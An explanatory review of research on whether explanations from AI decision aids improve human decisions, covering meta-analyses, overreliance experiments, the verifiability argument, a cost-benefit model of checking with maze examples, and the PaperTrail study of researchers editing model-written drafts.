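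Other things may matter more to users than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a tool for tracking their carbon footprints. They trusted it largely because researchers, not a company, had built it, and detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference. In an earlier essay, Atf and Lewis ask whether explanations fail to raise trust because people find them too technical, suspect manipulation or already hold opposing views. The meta-analysis does not test these possibilities.

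### Explanations and decisions

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled results on how accurately people decide. They found 393 articles and could use nine, which contained 44 comparisons. This table gives the effects of AI advice with explanations in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be combined. The last column gives the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall.

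| Compared with | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% interval | I² | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 85% | −0.54 to 1.71 |
| AI advice alone | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 57% | −0.59 to 0.74 |

People who saw an AI's advice and its explanations made much better decisions than people working alone, but hardly better ones than people who saw only the advice. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the advice. In the experiment reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an AI's predictions made people more accurate, and adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. The researchers point out that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could reasonably have credited the explanations with the improvement.

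A newer meta-analysis covers three times as many articles and reaches much the same conclusion. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared performance using AI advice with explanations to performance without AI (4,589 participants in total) and to performance using AI advice alone (7,706). Adding explanations to the advice improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (the most influential factors, similar cases or a counterfactual) made no significant difference.

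Both analyses cover only tasks where people choose among fixed options, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. The results may not carry over to agents that write code or book travel.

### Agreeing more often, right or wrong

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations. More worryingly, it could mean that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021).

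In many experiments, the AI is far more accurate than the participants. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will improve their decisions, even if it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, and an explanation raises acceptance from 70% to 90% for right and wrong answers alike:

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it |
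|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% |

The same change in users' behaviour looks like a success with a good AI and a failure with a poor one, which may explain some of the differences between experiments' results.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Human experts wrote some of the explanations. According to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the explanations made participants rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their decisions beyond what they achieved with its predictions alone.

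People and the AI together outperformed either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that this also happened when the AI gave only its answer and confidence, without an explanation.

Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern with language models. But in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. So explanations don't always make people more credulous, even on the same kind of question.

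### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and highlights it. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can quickly follow the highlighted one and check that it crosses no walls.

Most explanations in experiments report what influenced the AI rather than helping the reader check its answer. Highlighting can do either. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable source shows whether the AI's answer is right. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may be satisfied and never notice that the review ends by calling the film terrible. Spotting a bad explanation doesn't necessarily help either,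 because the AI may be right for the wrong reason, and the reader still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Some answers cannot be checked, even with an explanation. For example, a loan officer cannot verify that a borrower will repay, because repayment depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow checking and the study found no complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed checking and the study found complementary performance. The other three, including both of Bansal's, showed complementary performance that the explanations may not have caused.

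The fit may be so close because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Explanations are also hard to classify this way. Fok and Weld class the explanations of Bansal's LSAT questions as uncheckable, yet Cohen's students seem to have used ChatGPT-5's explanations to check answers to similar questions. Fok and Weld accept that checkability is a matter of degree, but this makes it harder to predict which explanations will help.

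On their account, whether an explanation is faithful is also largely irrelevant to a single decision, because people can check a path through a maze or a proof without knowing how the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people, mostly without realising it, weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by being right.

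Suppose the correct exit from a maze earns 100 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer unchecked takes no effort and earns 80 cents on average. Solving a hard maze alone always gives the right answer, but the person would pay 40 cents to avoid the effort, so this option is worth 60 cents. Following a highlighted path to check the AI's answer takes effort worth only 5 cents. One time in five the path is wrong and the person has to solve the maze, which adds effort worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 cents on average. Checking is therefore worth 100 − 5 − 8 = 87 cents, more than either alternative.

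In general, write *b* for the reward, *p* for the AI's accuracy, *s* for the effort of solving the problem alone and *c* for the effort of checking the explanation. Checking beats accepting when

*c* < (1 − *p*)(*b* − *s*).

For the hard maze, the limit is 0.2 × 60 = 12 cents. The next table shows each option's value in cents as circumstances change.

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
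|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Hard maze, written directions that take 25 cents' effort to follow | 80 | 60 | 67 |
| Easy maze, 5 cents' effort to solve and 4 to check | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, AI right 95% of the time | 95 | 60 | 93 |

The explanation reduces over-reliance only in the first row. Written directions take too much effort to follow, and in an easy maze people would catch the AI's mistakes without an explanation. The last row implies that once the AI is right 95% of the time, a sensible person stops checking and accepts every mistake it still makes.

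Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose among a maze's four possible exits with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Highlighted paths made people accept fewer wrong answers in the hardest mazes (50 squares wide) but not in easy ones (10 squares wide). Written directions ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

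The account doesn't easily explain the results from the medium mazes. The researchers expected highlighted paths to reduce over-reliance there too, found no such effect, and suggest that the mazes weren't hard enough. But almost any result would fit the account if researchers could revise their estimates of the effort involved after seeing the data. The fifth experiment partly addresses this objection by measuring how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

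The researchers apply the same reasoning to Bansal's results. Judging a review may be so easy that an explanation saves no effort, while an explanation of an LSAT question may be too complicated to help. This is plausible, but Bansal's study didn't measure effort. Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because the path is a complete proof and a wrong path always visibly breaks a rule.

### Evidence for each claim

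A tool called PaperTrail lets users check a language model's answers in a more realistic setting. It splits an answer about scientific papers into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It then shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which relevant findings the answer left out.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested it with 26 researchers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. While editing, they could put questions to the model, using PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface with links to source passages for the other. The experimenters measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

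reliance = 1 − (words changed ÷ words in the longer version).

They ignored common words such as "the". Someone who changed 75 of 300 words would score 0.75, and someone who changed nothing would score 1.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
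| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust (*p* = 0.015) and usability (*p* = 0.026), while reliance and confidence did not change significantly.

The cost-benefit account fits these results better than the idea that making answers checkable is enough, because the participants did not change their behaviour. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a question, and participants were asked to finish each draft in about 20 minutes. They were unpaid volunteers working on unfamiliar papers, so they had little to gain from a better text. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

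But the experiment did not vary the effort or the stakes, so it cannot confirm that account. Participants also reported almost the same mental workload with both interfaces, although anyone who skipped the checking would have avoided the effort it takes.

A simpler explanation is that PaperTrail annotated the model's answers in the chat, while the experimenters measured changes to the draft, which had no annotations. A participant who saw an unsupported claim in an answer had reason to doubt the model, but still had to find the weak sentences in the draft without help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface may have taken time from editing, or that people may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problem.

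No one assessed the quality of the edits, either. A participant who corrected the one false sentence in a draft would score nearly as high for reliance as one who never read the draft. So the result does not refute Fok and Weld's claim, which is about whether people reach the right answer.

### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more tended to keep more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06. Twenty-six people are too few to be sure that the two correlations differ, but there are good reasons to expect trust and reliance to diverge.

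A trust questionnaire typically measures people's general opinion of a system, whereas reliance is a decision about a particular output and depends on the alternatives. A researcher with ten minutes left may keep a paragraph they doubt because they have no time to write a better one. Conversely, in the maze experiments, the same people accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay went up. The AI was no worse than before, so their opinion of it need not have changed.

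Questionnaire ratings can even fall as performance improves. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues of designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These designs also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers, so they did not improve decisions overall.

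An experiment on explanations should record trust and behaviour separately, and count how often people accept right answers and wrong ones. It also needs a group that works without AI and a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation. The AI should not be much more accurate than the participants, or blind agreement will look like good judgement. Measuring how long people spend checking, and varying how much they gain by being right, would show whether an explanation failed because it was uninformative or because people had no reason to use it.

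Even judging people by how often they accept wrong answers can be unfair. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. Applying this standard requires an estimate of how well each person would have done alone, which is a good reason to have participants answer before they see the AI's advice.

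Most experiments also end before people can learn much about the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study lasted a single session, with about 30 tasks and no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten gave any group this feedback, and none varied it to measure its effect. Without feedback, people who doubt an AI's answer cannot check whether they were right to doubt it, so they cannot learn when to act on their doubts.
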